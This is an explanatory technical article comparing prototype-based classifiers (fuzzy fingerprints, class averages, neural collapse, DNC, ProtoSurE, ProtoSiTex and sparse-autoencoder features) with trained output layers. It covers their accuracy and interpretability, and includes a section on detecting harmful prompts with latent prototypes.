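Pereira and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the classifier to find out which steps its accuracy depends on. The simplest version adds up the embeddings of each class and keeps all the numbers in the sum. It then scales the sum and an input's embedding to the same length and compares them by the dot product, which amounts to comparing the input with the class average.

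On DailyDialog, this plain version scored 51.01, 0.2 points below the output layer. On MELD it scored 43.15, 3.8 points below. Setting all but the top 800 of the 1,024 units to zero raised the MELD score to 47.10. Keeping all the units but ranking them and giving them membership values raised it to 46.81 instead. The full fingerprint does both and scored 47.13.

So on MELD, either change alone recovers nearly all of the loss, and adding the other makes little difference. Once the lowest units are removed, replacing the numbers with fuzzy membership values adds 0.03 points on MELD and 0.56 on DailyDialog, though variation between random seeds might still explain the DailyDialog gain.

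Pereira and colleagues don't explain why the plain averages do so badly on MELD. One possibility is that a few units have large negative values in nearly every line, so they dominate the dot product and make all the classes look alike. Dropping the lowest units would remove them, and ranking would limit their influence because no membership value exceeds 1. If so, the fingerprint beats plain averages by limiting the effect of a few extreme values, which simpler methods could also do.

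### Comparison with stronger systems

Other systems score higher on the same datasets. CoMPM, which uses two RoBERTa models, reaches a macro-F1 of 53.15 on DailyDialog, 1.3 points above the fingerprints. On MELD, its weighted-F1 is 66.52, compared with 62.94 for the fingerprints. SUNET, which connects speakers and their lines in a graph, scores 64.03 on MELD. On DailyDialog, its micro-F1 is 3 points higher than that of the fingerprints. Micro-F1 pools the lines of all classes, by convention excluding neutral ones, and so gives more weight to common emotions.

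Pereira and colleagues describe their results as state-of-the-art level and note that their classifier is much simpler than these systems. The state-of-the-art description fits best for macro-F1, the measure they also used to select their models. COSMIC, which adds common-sense knowledge to RoBERTa, scores 0.8 points lower than the fingerprints on macro-F1 but about 2 points higher on the other two measures.

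Most of this gap comes from using a single encoder without extra components for tracking speakers and context. The fingerprints contribute very little to it, because the same encoder with an output layer instead also trails CoMPM and SUNET.

Pereira and colleagues also prompted several generative language models to name the emotion. The best, Llama 4 Scout, scored 33.93 on DailyDialog and 44.56 on MELD. It often assigned emotions to lines labelled neutral, which lowered its scores. This is weak evidence against generative models in general, because nobody had trained these models on the datasets' labelling conventions and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable.

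### Speakers, searches and speech

The clearest loss is in speaker identification. On lines from *Friends*, Ribeiro and colleagues reached 70.56% accuracy with a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa and 68.74% with fingerprints of 409 units, a drop of 1.8 points, or about 6% more errors. Accuracy changed little beyond about 150 units and levelled off slightly below that of the output layer, so the fingerprint seems to lack something that more units would not add.

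In search, the loss depended on the encoder. The small loss that Raposo and colleagues found came with an encoder trained for search. With an ordinary RoBERTa, the best fingerprints did slightly better than the embeddings, with a mean average precision of 0.016 against 0.012, but both scores are too low for either method to be usable. The search encoder was trained to produce large dot products for matching texts, so it makes sense that replacing the dot product would reduce its accuracy more.

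Raposo and colleagues also shortened both representations, using principal component analysis for the embeddings. This method compresses a list of numbers while keeping as much of its variation as possible. The compressed embeddings kept more of their performance than fingerprints of the same size. At eight numbers or fewer, both did equally badly. A practical advantage of fingerprints is that anyone can shorten them without first processing the whole document collection.

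*Tackling Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech* (2025), an entry in a challenge on detecting cognitive decline, applied fuzzy fingerprints to embeddings from a ready-made speaker-recognition encoder. The fingerprints had F1 scores of 38.4 and 47.9, compared with 34.7 and 45.9 for a support vector machine. But the two classifiers used recordings of different speaking tasks, which could explain the difference.

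### What would it cost to remove the transformer?

The dialogue studies measure how much accuracy a model loses when fuzzy fingerprints replace its output layer. For seven emotions and 768 units, that layer has 7 × 768 weights and 7 offsets, or 5,383 numbers. This is about 0.004% of the model, since the version of RoBERTa beneath the layer has about 125 million. The fingerprints replace the layer only after fine-tuning has arranged the embeddings so that the classes are easy to separate.

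Word fingerprints don't use a transformer. Pereira and colleagues (2023) write that pretrained language models have "largely surpassed" them, but give no figures for the gap. The older studies compared word fingerprints with other methods of their time. Rosa, Carvalho and Batista found in *Detecting a Tweet's Topic within a Large Number of Portuguese Twitter Trends* that the fingerprints beat support vector machines and a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples.

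If word fingerprints are about as accurate as other good classifiers that count words, as the tests on tweets and company descriptions suggest, they should trail fine-tuned transformers by about as much as those classifiers do. In the comparisons described earlier, that gap ranged from 1.5 points on news topics to 16 on Amazon data. This is a rough guess based on other methods and datasets, but it suggests that using word fingerprints loses many times more accuracy than replacing the output layer.

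Recognizing emotion in conversation is probably one of the tasks where fuzzy fingerprints lose more accuracy. Word counts might be enough to label "This city is full of jerks" as disgust, which the embedding fingerprints do correctly. The fingerprints also correctly label "Whatever you say!" as anger, though none of its three words expresses anger by itself.

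## When can class averages replace a trained output layer?

Class averages can replace a trained output layer when the embeddings of each class cluster closely around their average and the averages are evenly spread. Long training on balanced data produces almost exactly this arrangement, which may help explain why Pereira and colleagues lost so little accuracy when they replaced an output layer with fingerprints. The arrangement is less reliable in fine-tuned language models. With frozen encoders, the plain nearest-average rule can be about ten points less accurate than a trained layer, although a better measure of distance sometimes recovers most of the loss.

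### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers long after the classifiers labelled nearly all their training images correctly. They used three network designs and seven datasets, gave every class the same number of images, and went through the data 300 or 350 times. During this extra training, the embeddings kept moving towards a simple pattern, which the researchers named neural collapse.

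Let z be an embedding, m_c the average of the training embeddings of class c, g the average over all classes, and C the number of classes. Neural collapse consists of four trends:

1. The spread within each class shrinks, so z − m_c → 0 for the training examples of class c.
2. The averages spread out evenly. The lengths ‖m_c − g‖ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors m_c − g approaches −1/(C − 1).
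3. The output layer's weights w_c become proportional to m_c − g.
4. The class with the highest score w_c · z + b_c becomes the class with the smallest distance ‖z − m_c‖.

If all the angles are equal, their cosine must be −1/(C − 1). The vectors m_c − g add up to zero because g is the mean of the m_c. If each vector has length 1 and each pair has cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. Setting this to zero gives q = −1/(C − 1). The angle between any two vectors is then 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 degrees for ten, and almost exactly 90 degrees for a thousand.

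The fourth trend follows from the second and third. As in the earlier derivation of the boundary, comparing the squared distances cancels the input's squared length, ‖z − g‖². Once the averages are equally far from g, ‖m_c − g‖² cancels too, so the nearest average is the one with the largest product (z − g)·(m_c − g). If the weights are proportional to m_c − g and the offsets b_c have adjusted to match, the output layer ranks the classes by the same product.

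For example, suppose three classes have averages A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), so that g = (0, 0), and the output layer's weights are five times the averages. An input at (0.6, 0.5) scores 3.0 for A, 0.7 for B and −3.7 for C. Its squared distances to the averages are 0.4, 1.3 and 3.1, so both rules assign it to A.

The output layer and the nearest-average rule can disagree if the class averages differ in length. Suppose classes A, B and C have averages (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (0, −2), which are still centred on zero, and the output layer uses them as weights with equal offsets. An input at (0.5, 0.8) scores 0.5 for A and 1.1 for B, so the output layer chooses B. But its squared distance is 0.89 to A's average and 3.69 to B's, so the nearest-average rule chooses A.

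The two rules can agree even on new inputs that lie far from every class average. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the embeddings of unseen images did not collapse in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Papyan and colleagues nevertheless found that the rules disagreed on fewer test images as training went on. Both results can hold because the second and third trends concern only the averages and the weights. If both trends hold exactly, the rules agree on every input.

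It is less clear whether collapse improves accuracy. After the networks learned their training images, further training raised test accuracy in 18 of Papyan and colleagues' 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. But one network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* also describes settings where networks did worse on new data and on new tasks when they collapsed more in training.

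### Where collapse is incomplete

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists balanced classes and noise-free labels among the conditions for neural collapse. DailyDialog doesn't meet the first condition because most of its lines are neutral, and it probably doesn't meet the second because its labels are debatable.

The length of training also matters. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is gradual. It begins before the training errors disappear, so a network whose training stops early has only partly collapsed. Even long training seldom completes the collapse. In *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) attribute this partly to the last layers' limited ability to rearrange the features they receive from earlier layers.

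Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the spread within classes as BERT learned two tasks: classifying online comments as toxic or not, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps.

That study tested only the first trend, so BERT's averages might still have worked well as a classifier. In a more direct test, Pereira and colleagues' version with plain class averages nearly matched the output layer on DailyDialog but fell well short of it on MELD. That version compared the directions of the embeddings without first subtracting the overall average g, which may explain some of the loss on MELD.

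Rare classes also tend to have averages that are too long, a problem that *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (2026) analyses for image classifiers that learn new classes from a few pictures. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and the average over all possible members of the class has length 0.6. The average of n examples has an expected squared length of 0.36 + 0.64/n, because chance deviations only cancel out over many examples. Its length is about 0.60 for 500 examples but 0.70 for five.

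The extra length comes from quirks of the five examples, which new members of the class don't share. If the classifier rescales all averages to length 1, as many do, a new member has an expected similarity of 0.60 to the average of 500 examples but only about 0.52 to the average of five. The rare class therefore tends to lose when similarities are close. The paper's remedy is to estimate how much the similarity has shrunk and lengthen the average to offset some or all of the shrinkage.

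### Training the encoder for the rule

Another option is to train the encoder for the nearest-average rule from the start. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) removed the output layer from standard image networks and trained them this way on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The method, DNC, divides the embeddings of each class into four clusters and stores the average of each cluster. It assigns an input to the class with the nearest cluster average.

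DNC training alternates between two steps. The first groups recent embeddings into clusters and moves the stored averages slightly towards them. The second adjusts the encoder so that each image lies closer to an average of its own class and farther from the averages of other classes. This made training only about 5% slower.

Storing several averages per class helps when a class has several clusters. Suppose half of class A lies at 0 on a line and the other half at 10, while all of class B lies at 4. The average of A is 5, where A has no members, and the classifier wrongly assigns every input at 0 to B because 4 is closer. Storing 0 and 10 as two averages for A fixes this. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, keep several prototypes per class because their "abnormal" class covers different kinds of damage to the gut.

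On ImageNet, DNC scored 0.24 to 0.32 points above an ordinary output layer with each of four networks. With one of them, ResNet101, the score depended on the number of class averages.

| Classifier on ResNet101 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| One average per class | 77.31% |
| Two | 77.54% |
| Three | 77.68% |
| Four | 77.80% |
| Output layer | 77.52% |

With a single average per class, DNC is slightly less accurate than the output layer. With four, it is 0.28 points more accurate, a difference of 140 of the 50,000 validation images, so it's best to regard the two as about equally accurate. The four averages also make DNC more flexible than an output layer, which has one list of weights per class. DNC has fewer numbers to learn, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, but more to store. Its 4,000 averages contain 8.2 million numbers, compared with about 2 million in the output layer.

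In another version, Wang and colleagues replaced each average with the closest training image for the last 10 of 100 training passes. With the smaller ResNet50, accuracy fell from 76.49% to 76.37%, still above the output layer's 76.20%. A person can see which of the four photographs representing "goose" an input matched, but not why the encoder represents the two as similar.

### Averages on a frozen encoder

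A frozen encoder has not been trained on the classes it is used to separate, so their embeddings may not form compact groups. In *IDEAL*, Angelov, Kangin and Zhang tested how well prototypes work in this case. They used a vision transformer, an image encoder built like a language model, to embed the training images. They then grouped the embeddings into clusters and assigned each input to the class of the nearest cluster average. They used a tenth as many clusters as training images, which gives 5,000 clusters for CIFAR-10 and about 50 per class for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

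| Dataset | Frozen, random images as prototypes | Frozen, cluster averages | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.23% | 95.59% | 98.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.39% | 79.12% | 90.29% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 82.76% | 91.43% | 95.17% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.42% | 94.46% | 96.26% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 90.83% | 94.07% | 94.41% |
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 98.55% | 99.32% | 98.97% |

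Replacing the trained output layer with class averages loses little accuracy on pet breeds and none on STL-10. But the error rate roughly doubles on CIFAR-100 and triples on CIFAR-10. The accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 is three points, which is large relative to the error rate because both accuracies are high. The gap also depends heavily on the quality of the encoder. With VGG-16, a much older network, it was 16.6 points on CIFAR-10.

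After fine-tuning, the choice of prototypes hardly mattered. On CIFAR-100, using random training images as prototypes gave 89.90% accuracy and using cluster averages gave 90.48%, almost the same as the output layer's 90.29%. Neural collapse would produce this result, because when all embeddings of a class lie close together, any of them can represent the class.

With the frozen encoder, replacing each cluster average with the nearest training image lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.59% to 94.04%, a larger drop than using real images caused in DNC. Letting the nine nearest prototypes vote raised accuracy to 95.34%, but a user then has nine images to look at instead of one.

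Freezing the encoder also has advantages. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 took about 16,000 seconds, while the frozen version took 925. When Angelov and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on CIFAR-10 and then built prototypes for CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.49%, nearly six points lower than without fine-tuning. In another test, on bird photographs, coloured squares marked some of the classes, but only in the training images. The frozen encoder outscored the fine-tuned one by 14.1 points, presumably because the fine-tuned one had learned to rely on the squares.

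### Other classifiers on the same embeddings

The gaps in the table combine the effect of freezing the encoder with the effect of using prototypes. Separating the two effects requires comparing prototypes with an output layer trained on the same frozen embeddings.

*What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) compares prototypes built from scans of objects with trained output layers. Logistic regression, a standard way to train an output layer, came within 0.5 points of the full prototype system on one dataset and beat it on two others. On one of those two, the prototypes alone beat logistic regression by 2.6 to 3.8 points. The gap between two kinds of trained output layer was just as large. Logistic regression beat a softmax layer by 58.6% to 52.9% on the first dataset and lost to it by 91.6% to 94.7% on another. So how much accuracy prototypes appear to give up depends partly on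 which output layer researchers compare them with.

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) tests frozen text embeddings with only a few labelled examples per class. With the encoder BGE-large, the nearest-average rule and a well-tuned logistic regression were the two best methods. With E5-Mistral, an encoder made from a large language model, the nearest-average rule fell far behind. The logistic regression scored 3 to 4 points lower when its main setting was left at the default.

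On E5-Mistral, one of the methods that beat logistic regression was shrinkage LDA, which is itself a kind of nearest-average rule. It differs in how it measures distance. The ordinary distance treats all the numbers in an embedding alike, even if some vary widely within every class and reveal little about it. LDA corrects for this with the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (z − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m_c)

where the matrix Σ records how much the numbers vary within classes and how they vary together. "Shrinkage" refers to a way of making the estimate of Σ more stable when there are few examples.

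Suppose an embedding has two numbers that vary independently within each class, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The class averages are A = (0, 0) and B = (4, 4), and the input is (6, 1). The squared Euclidean distances are 36 + 1 = 37 to A and 4 + 9 = 13 to B, so B is closer. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared difference by that number's variance, which gives 0.36 + 1 = 1.36 for A and 0.04 + 9 = 9.04 for B, so A is closer. Both of the input's numbers are within one standard deviation of A's, but its second number is three standard deviations from B's.

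If all classes share the same Σ, the boundary between any two is still flat, for the same reason as with the ordinary distance. The classifier is then an output layer whose weights come from a formula. These weights are harder to check by hand than a plain average because Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries for an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

### Detecting harmful prompts

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance to decide whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. Developers usually fine-tune a separate language model, called a guard model, to do this. The paper's classifier, MLPM, instead uses the embeddings that the original language model already computes as it reads the prompt.

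A language model processes text in layers, each with its own embeddings. At each layer, MLPM compares the embedding at the end of the prompt with the average embeddings for safe and harmful prompts and turns the distances into a probability. It combines these probabilities using trained weights, many of them zero. MLPM therefore still has a small trained output layer, but its inputs are one probability per layer instead of thousands of unexplained numbers.

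The table gives average F1 scores on eight test datasets for four language models.

| Distance | Layers used | Llama | Mistral | OLMo2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Last | 77.17 | 77.39 | 83.61 | 74.97 |
| Ordinary | Several | 83.73 | 80.38 | 85.74 | 78.96 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.25 | 84.18 | 89.44 | 85.36 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |

In the last layer, changing only the distance measure adds 6 to 10 points, so plain averages do badly here even though the embeddings contain most of the necessary information. Using several layers adds at most another 3.4 points.

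WildGuard, the best of five guard models in the comparison, scored 88.93. MLPM beat it with OLMo2 but not with the other three language models. Most of the lead with OLMo2 comes from one dataset, ToxicChat, where MLPM scored 76.5 and WildGuard 70.1. Still, matching a specialised model is impressive for a method that adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process a prompt and works reasonably well with 1,000 training examples.

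The result also depends on how developers trained the language model. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied MLPM to earlier versions of OLMo2, the average F1 rose from 54 to 72 between 1 billion and 40 billion tokens (word pieces) of training. It rose only 6 more points by 5 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning on example responses then added another 10. Although nobody designed that training for MLPM, it seems to have moved harmful and safe prompts further apart.

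### The cost of ranking

The search experiment by Raposo and colleagues isolates the effect of replacing numbers with ranks in fuzzy fingerprints. They used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, with 6,980 test queries from the search engine Bing. Each passage had its own fingerprint, so no class averages were involved. The fingerprints kept all 768 units, so ranking discarded only the sizes and signs of the numbers. With the encoder trained for search, ranking lowered the mean average precision by about 9%, from 0.260 to 0.237.

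The loss was that small only with a membership function that falls steeply at first. With a function that stays above 0.9 for the first 90% of ranks, mean average precision dropped to 0.073. When every list contains every unit and nearly all of them count the same, all passages get similar scores.

With plain RoBERTa, fingerprints and dot products both scored below 0.02, because the encoder had never learned to place a question near its answer.

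## Can text prototypes be made readable?

Researchers have tried to make text prototypes readable either by showing training sentences that resemble each prototype or by building the classifier from features that have names or descriptions. Classifiers with sentence prototypes match ordinary fine-tuned networks on simple tasks but can lose several points when a text has more than one label. The sentences shown describe the prototype only roughly and can mislead. Feature descriptions can mislead too, but they are easier to test.

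### How sentence prototypes work

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, present ProtoSurE, a system that explains how a large language model labels texts, such as hotel reviews that are positive or negative. The team first prompted the language model to label 2,000 texts per dataset. They then trained a simpler model to give the same labels by comparing sentences with prototypes. The procedure is:

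1. Split each text into sentences at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks.
2. Turn each sentence into an embedding with a pretrained encoder, giving more weight to the words that seem to have influenced the language model most.
3. Group the embeddings of all training sentences into K clusters, and use the average of each cluster as a prototype.
4. Find the training sentence closest to each prototype, to show to users.
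5. For a new text, compute the cosine similarity between every sentence and every prototype.
6. Multiply each similarity by a trained weight for the class, and add up the results over all prototypes and sentences.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score for class c is

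s_c = Σ_i Σ_k w_ck · cos(h_i, p_k)

where h_i is the embedding of sentence i, p_k is prototype k and w_ck is the weight of that prototype for the class. The class with the highest score wins.

The prototypes can stay at the cluster averages or move during training. Letting them move raised agreement with the language model by 1.0 to 1.6 points, so Wei and colleagues' main version lets them move. After training, a developer has to look up the sentences nearest to each prototype again.

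Wei and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a three-sentence hotel review. The table shows the strongest match for each sentence.

| Sentence | Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless room, comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Staff helped with late check-in | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Few cold pastries, excellent coffee | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

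The contributions add up to 2.02. Wei and colleagues give the negative score as 0.61 in one place and 0.45 in another, but the review counts as positive either way.

This is much easier to follow than a list of numbered units. But although half of the sentence in the third row is a complaint, it adds 0.45 to the positive score, apparently because it is about breakfast and the breakfast prototype has a positive weight.

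The table also leaves out most of the calculation, because every sentence has some similarity to every prototype. With 40 prototypes, three sentences produce 120 products per class. If the 117 products missing from the table averaged only 0.01, they would add 1.17 to the score.

These tasks, which have two to four classes, need fairly few prototypes. On hotel reviews, agreement with Llama 3.1 8B, one of four language models in the study, was 96.7% with 10 prototypes, 98.0% with 40 and 98.2% with 100. A user could read ten prototype sentences in a minute. On DailyDialog, fuzzy fingerprints with ten units did little better than always answering "neutral", but that task has seven classes and is harder.

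### Imitating a classifier or replacing it

ProtoSurE is a surrogate, a model that imitates another model to explain it. Users still get their labels from the language model. The surrogate's sums explain its own label exactly, but they explain the language model's label only if the two models work in similar ways.

Across four language models and four datasets, the surrogate gave the same label as the language model for 89.6% of texts on average, with a range of 70.2% to 98.7%. So for about one text in ten, the surrogate explains a label that the language model did not give. Even when the labels agree, the language model may have reached its answer differently, as in Rudin's example of a surrogate that wrongly implied a model used race.

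Wei and colleagues removed the sentence that the surrogate rated most important and had the language model classify the text again. The label changed in 18.7% of cases, compared with 15.8% for the best of four standard explanation methods. The surrogate therefore identifies some of the sentences that affect the language model's label, but its lead over the other methods is small. Those methods score single words, so the team had to average their scores over each sentence.

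Wei and colleagues call the surrogate's rate of agreement with the language model "accuracy", which is easy to misread. Suppose a language model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and a surrogate agrees with it on 90. With two classes, the surrogate could be right on anywhere from 80 to 100 reviews, depending on which ones they disagree about. Wei and colleagues don't report the surrogate's accuracy on the true labels or compare it with a fine-tuned network, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by using sentence prototypes. Some of their figures also conflict. Agreement with Llama 3.2 3B on consumer complaints is 80.1% in one table and 87.4% in another.

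### Prototypes that make the decision

In *ProtoSiTex*, Nareti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use prototypes to make the decision itself, including for texts that need several labels. They collected 3,002 hotel reviews, and annotators marked which of eight aspects, such as food or location, each review covers.

ProtoSiTex splits reviews at commas and semicolons as well as at sentence ends, because a reviewer may praise the view and complain about the staff in one sentence. It assigns each piece to the most similar prototype. A small network gives each prototype a score for every label. For each label, the classifier adds up the scores of the review's pieces and caps the total at 1, so three pieces that each score 0.4 for "food" give 1 rather than 1.2. Nareti and colleagues describe a prototype by collecting the training pieces closest to it and asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise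 what they have in common.

ProtoSiTex's label scores are harder for a person to check than ProtoSurE's. ProtoSurE gives each prototype a fixed weight for each class, while ProtoSiTex recalculates a prototype's scores for every text, using a mixture of that text's own pieces. The same food prototype can therefore count differently in two reviews. Nareti and colleagues call ProtoSiTex "semi-interpretable", partly because of steps like this.

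Their study allows a fair comparison of accuracy in one respect, because they also fine-tuned the same encoders without prototypes. The table shows macro-F1 for the hotel aspects and accuracy for ProtoSiTex's other tasks. The percentages for ProtoSurE measure agreement with Llama 3.1 8B.

| System | Dataset | Encoder | Prototypes | Score | Same encoder, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoSurE | Hotel reviews | GTE | 10–100 tried | 98.4% agreement | None |
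| ProtoSurE | Consumer complaints | GTE | 10–100 tried | 83.2% agreement | None |
| ProtoSiTex | Hotel aspects | RoBERTa-Large | 4–64 tried | 87.22 | 87.23 |
| ProtoSiTex | IMDb film reviews | RoBERTa-Large | 4–64 tried | 96.57 | 96.34 |
| ProtoSiTex | Emotions in tweets | RoBERTa-Large | 4–64 tried | 84.17 | 83.18 |
| ProtoSiTex | Hotel aspects | Llama 3.2 3B | 4–64 tried | 78.52 | 84.14 |
| ProtoSiTex | IMDb film reviews | Llama 3.2 3B | 4–64 tried | 96.89 | 96.72 |
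| ProtoSiTex | Emotions in tweets | Llama 3.2 3B | 4–64 tried | 83.81 | 82.69 |

Nareti and colleagues tested ProtoSiTex with six encoders. On film reviews and tweets, which have one label per text, it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned network with every encoder, by 0.03 to 1.2 points. On hotel aspects, the kind of task ProtoSiTex was designed for, it scored lower with every encoder. The loss was negligible with RoBERTa-Large, which the main results use, but between 1.7 and 5.6 points with the other five.

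The comparison on hotel aspects may make ProtoSiTex look better than it is, because it learned from labels for individual pieces of each review, while the ordinary networks presumably learned only from labels for whole reviews.

A macro-F1 of 78.52 is also less impressive than it looks. Two older prototype systems in the same comparison, ProSeNet and ProtoLens, have identical results on hotel aspects, with a macro-F1 of 74.31 and a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. Balanced accuracy averages how often a classifier is right when a label applies and when it doesn't, so a classifier that always gives the same answer gets 50%. The two systems almost certainly assigned all eight aspects to every review. If so, ProtoSiTex with Llama scores only about 4 points higher than a classifier that ignores the text.

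Those failures also make the comparison a poor guide to the older systems. ProSeNet (2019) compares whole documents with prototypes, while ProtoryNet (2023) compares single sentences and follows the sequence of matches through the text. ProtoTEx (2022) and Proto-lm (2023) add prototypes to pretrained language models. In Nareti and colleagues' tests on IMDb, these four systems scored between 86.7% and 92.4%, compared with 96.3% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large. But they don't all use the same encoder, so the gap may have little to do with prototypes. On tweets with four possible emotions, Proto-lm scored 22%, worse than random guessing, which suggests a problem with the setup.

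ProtoLens matches prototypes with short spans of the input and aligns those prototypes with real training sentences. Its results can depend heavily on who runs the test. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024), which introduced ProtoLens, reports that it beat every competing method on every dataset. Nareti and colleagues measured 91.1% on IMDb but only 50.6% on tweets.

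Independent evidence is scarce, as only 2 of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed concern text.

### Does the nearest sentence describe the prototype?

A prototype is a list of numbers, and the sentence shown with it is only the closest one in the training data. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, which measure how much a sentence is about staff and how much it praises. "The staff were lovely" is (0.8, 0.6) and "The staff were rude" is (0.8, −0.6). A cluster of eleven sentences with the first embedding and nine with the second averages (0.8, 0.06).

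The similarity between this prototype and the praise is 0.84, so users would see "The staff were lovely" as its description. But its similarity to the complaint is almost as high, at 0.75. The prototype stands for staff in general, which users couldn't tell from that sentence.

Something like this may have happened in ProtoSurE. Wei and colleagues explain two hotel reviews in which prototype 4 appears, describing it as staff friendliness in the positive review and as staff issues in the negative one. The explanations might come from two separately trained surrogates, in which case the two prototypes share only a number. If they come from the same surrogate, neither description is right.

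A developer can make the description exact by replacing the prototype with the embedding of a real example, a step called projection. ProtoPNet does this with image patches. In the staff example, the prototype would move to (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to the praise would become 1, and its similarity to the complaint would fall from 0.75 to 0.28.

Projection therefore changes the classifier as well as the explanation. The old weights no longer suit the new similarities, so the developer should retrain them. Accuracy may still fall because prototypes can no longer lie between examples. In the image experiments described earlier, using real images instead of averages reduced accuracy very little with an encoder trained for prototypes, but more with a frozen one. The closest figure for text is the 1.0 to 1.6 points that ProtoSurE loses when its prototypes stay at the cluster averages. But those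 averages aren't real sentences, so projection could reduce accuracy by more or less than that.

Even an exact example doesn't show which of its properties matter to the classifier. A sentence about staff who helped with a late check-in could match another because of the staff, the check-in or the praise. Elhadri and colleagues note that showing several examples helps, but users still have to guess what the examples have in common. ProtoSiTex uses Gemini to summarize the common theme, but Gemini could find one that the classifier doesn't use.

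Elhadri and colleagues also discuss a proposal to require prototype sentences to have a standard form, such as an affirmative statement in the active voice. That would make the sentences easier to read, but not better descriptions of the numbers.

The survey more usefully suggests changing one property of the input and checking whether the prototype still matches. This might mean changing a bird's colour in an image, and in text a user could replace "lovely" with "rude". That replacement would lower the similarity to the original staff prototype only from 0.84 to 0.75, which shows that praise hardly affects the match.

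### Features with names

Developers can build prototypes from features that people can name, instead of explaining the prototypes afterwards. Word-count fingerprints use words as the features. Recent work mostly uses features that sparse autoencoders extract from a language model's activity.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) reduces a text classifier to 20 such features, called concepts. Its method, ClassifSAE, trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the original model's labels from those features alone. On a dataset of news topics, the concepts included technology companies and cybersecurity.

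To check that 20 concepts were enough, Le Bail and colleagues rebuilt the original model's embedding from them and passed it through the rest of the model. Across the seven language models they used, 96% to 98% of labels stayed the same. Like Wei and colleagues' figure, this measures agreement with a model, not accuracy. But the original model's last layers still produce the label, so the method stays closer to that model than a separate surrogate does.

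Le Bail and colleagues also found a trade-off between how much concepts influence the label and how easy they are to interpret. With BERT, removing a ClassifSAE concept changed the label in 10% of the texts where the concept was active, compared with 30% for a competing method, HI-Concept. However, HI-Concept's concepts were active in 39% of texts on average, and those texts had less in common.

ClassifSAE did better on both counts with Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, so the trade-off doesn't always hold. The measure of interpretability is also indirect. It uses a sentence encoder to calculate the similarity between texts that share a concept, and no people judged the concepts. A concept that is active in nearly every text can't score well, because its texts are no more alike than any others. ClassifSAE's training penalises concepts that are active in more than 10% of texts, so part of its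 advantage on this measure comes from that penalty.

Dugan and colleagues test their descriptions more directly in their work on AI-written text. They give a language model the description of a feature and 50 documents, and ask it to estimate how active the feature is in each. They keep the feature only if the estimates have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the true values. The table shows how much this filter lowers F1 on texts from the training sources and on texts from new sources.

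| Where the features come from | Same sources, all features | Same sources, filtered | New sources, all features | New sources, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 91.4 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 80.9 |
| Original language model, autoencoder trained further on the task's texts | 92.6 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 97.5 | 96.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |

The filter usually lowers accuracy by 2 points or less, though in one case by 8. The choice of language model affects accuracy more. The fine-tuned detector did much worse on new sources than on familiar ones. A classifier built on its features has nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, so readable features can preserve a network's accuracy, but they also preserve its failures.

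Readable features make some of those failures easier to spot. In peer reviews, one feature that pointed to GPT-4o was a particular use of colons after bold headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 AI-written ones. A person can decide whether such a formatting habit is fair evidence or a quirk of the dataset, which they couldn't do for unit 588 of an embedding, and can remove the feature if necessary.

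A description can also be too broad and still pass the test. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and the data contain "Tom" only in that position, the description will probably be just "Tom". In an informal check with search patterns written by language models, Dugan and colleagues found that about half of the descriptions they examined were nearly perfect, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

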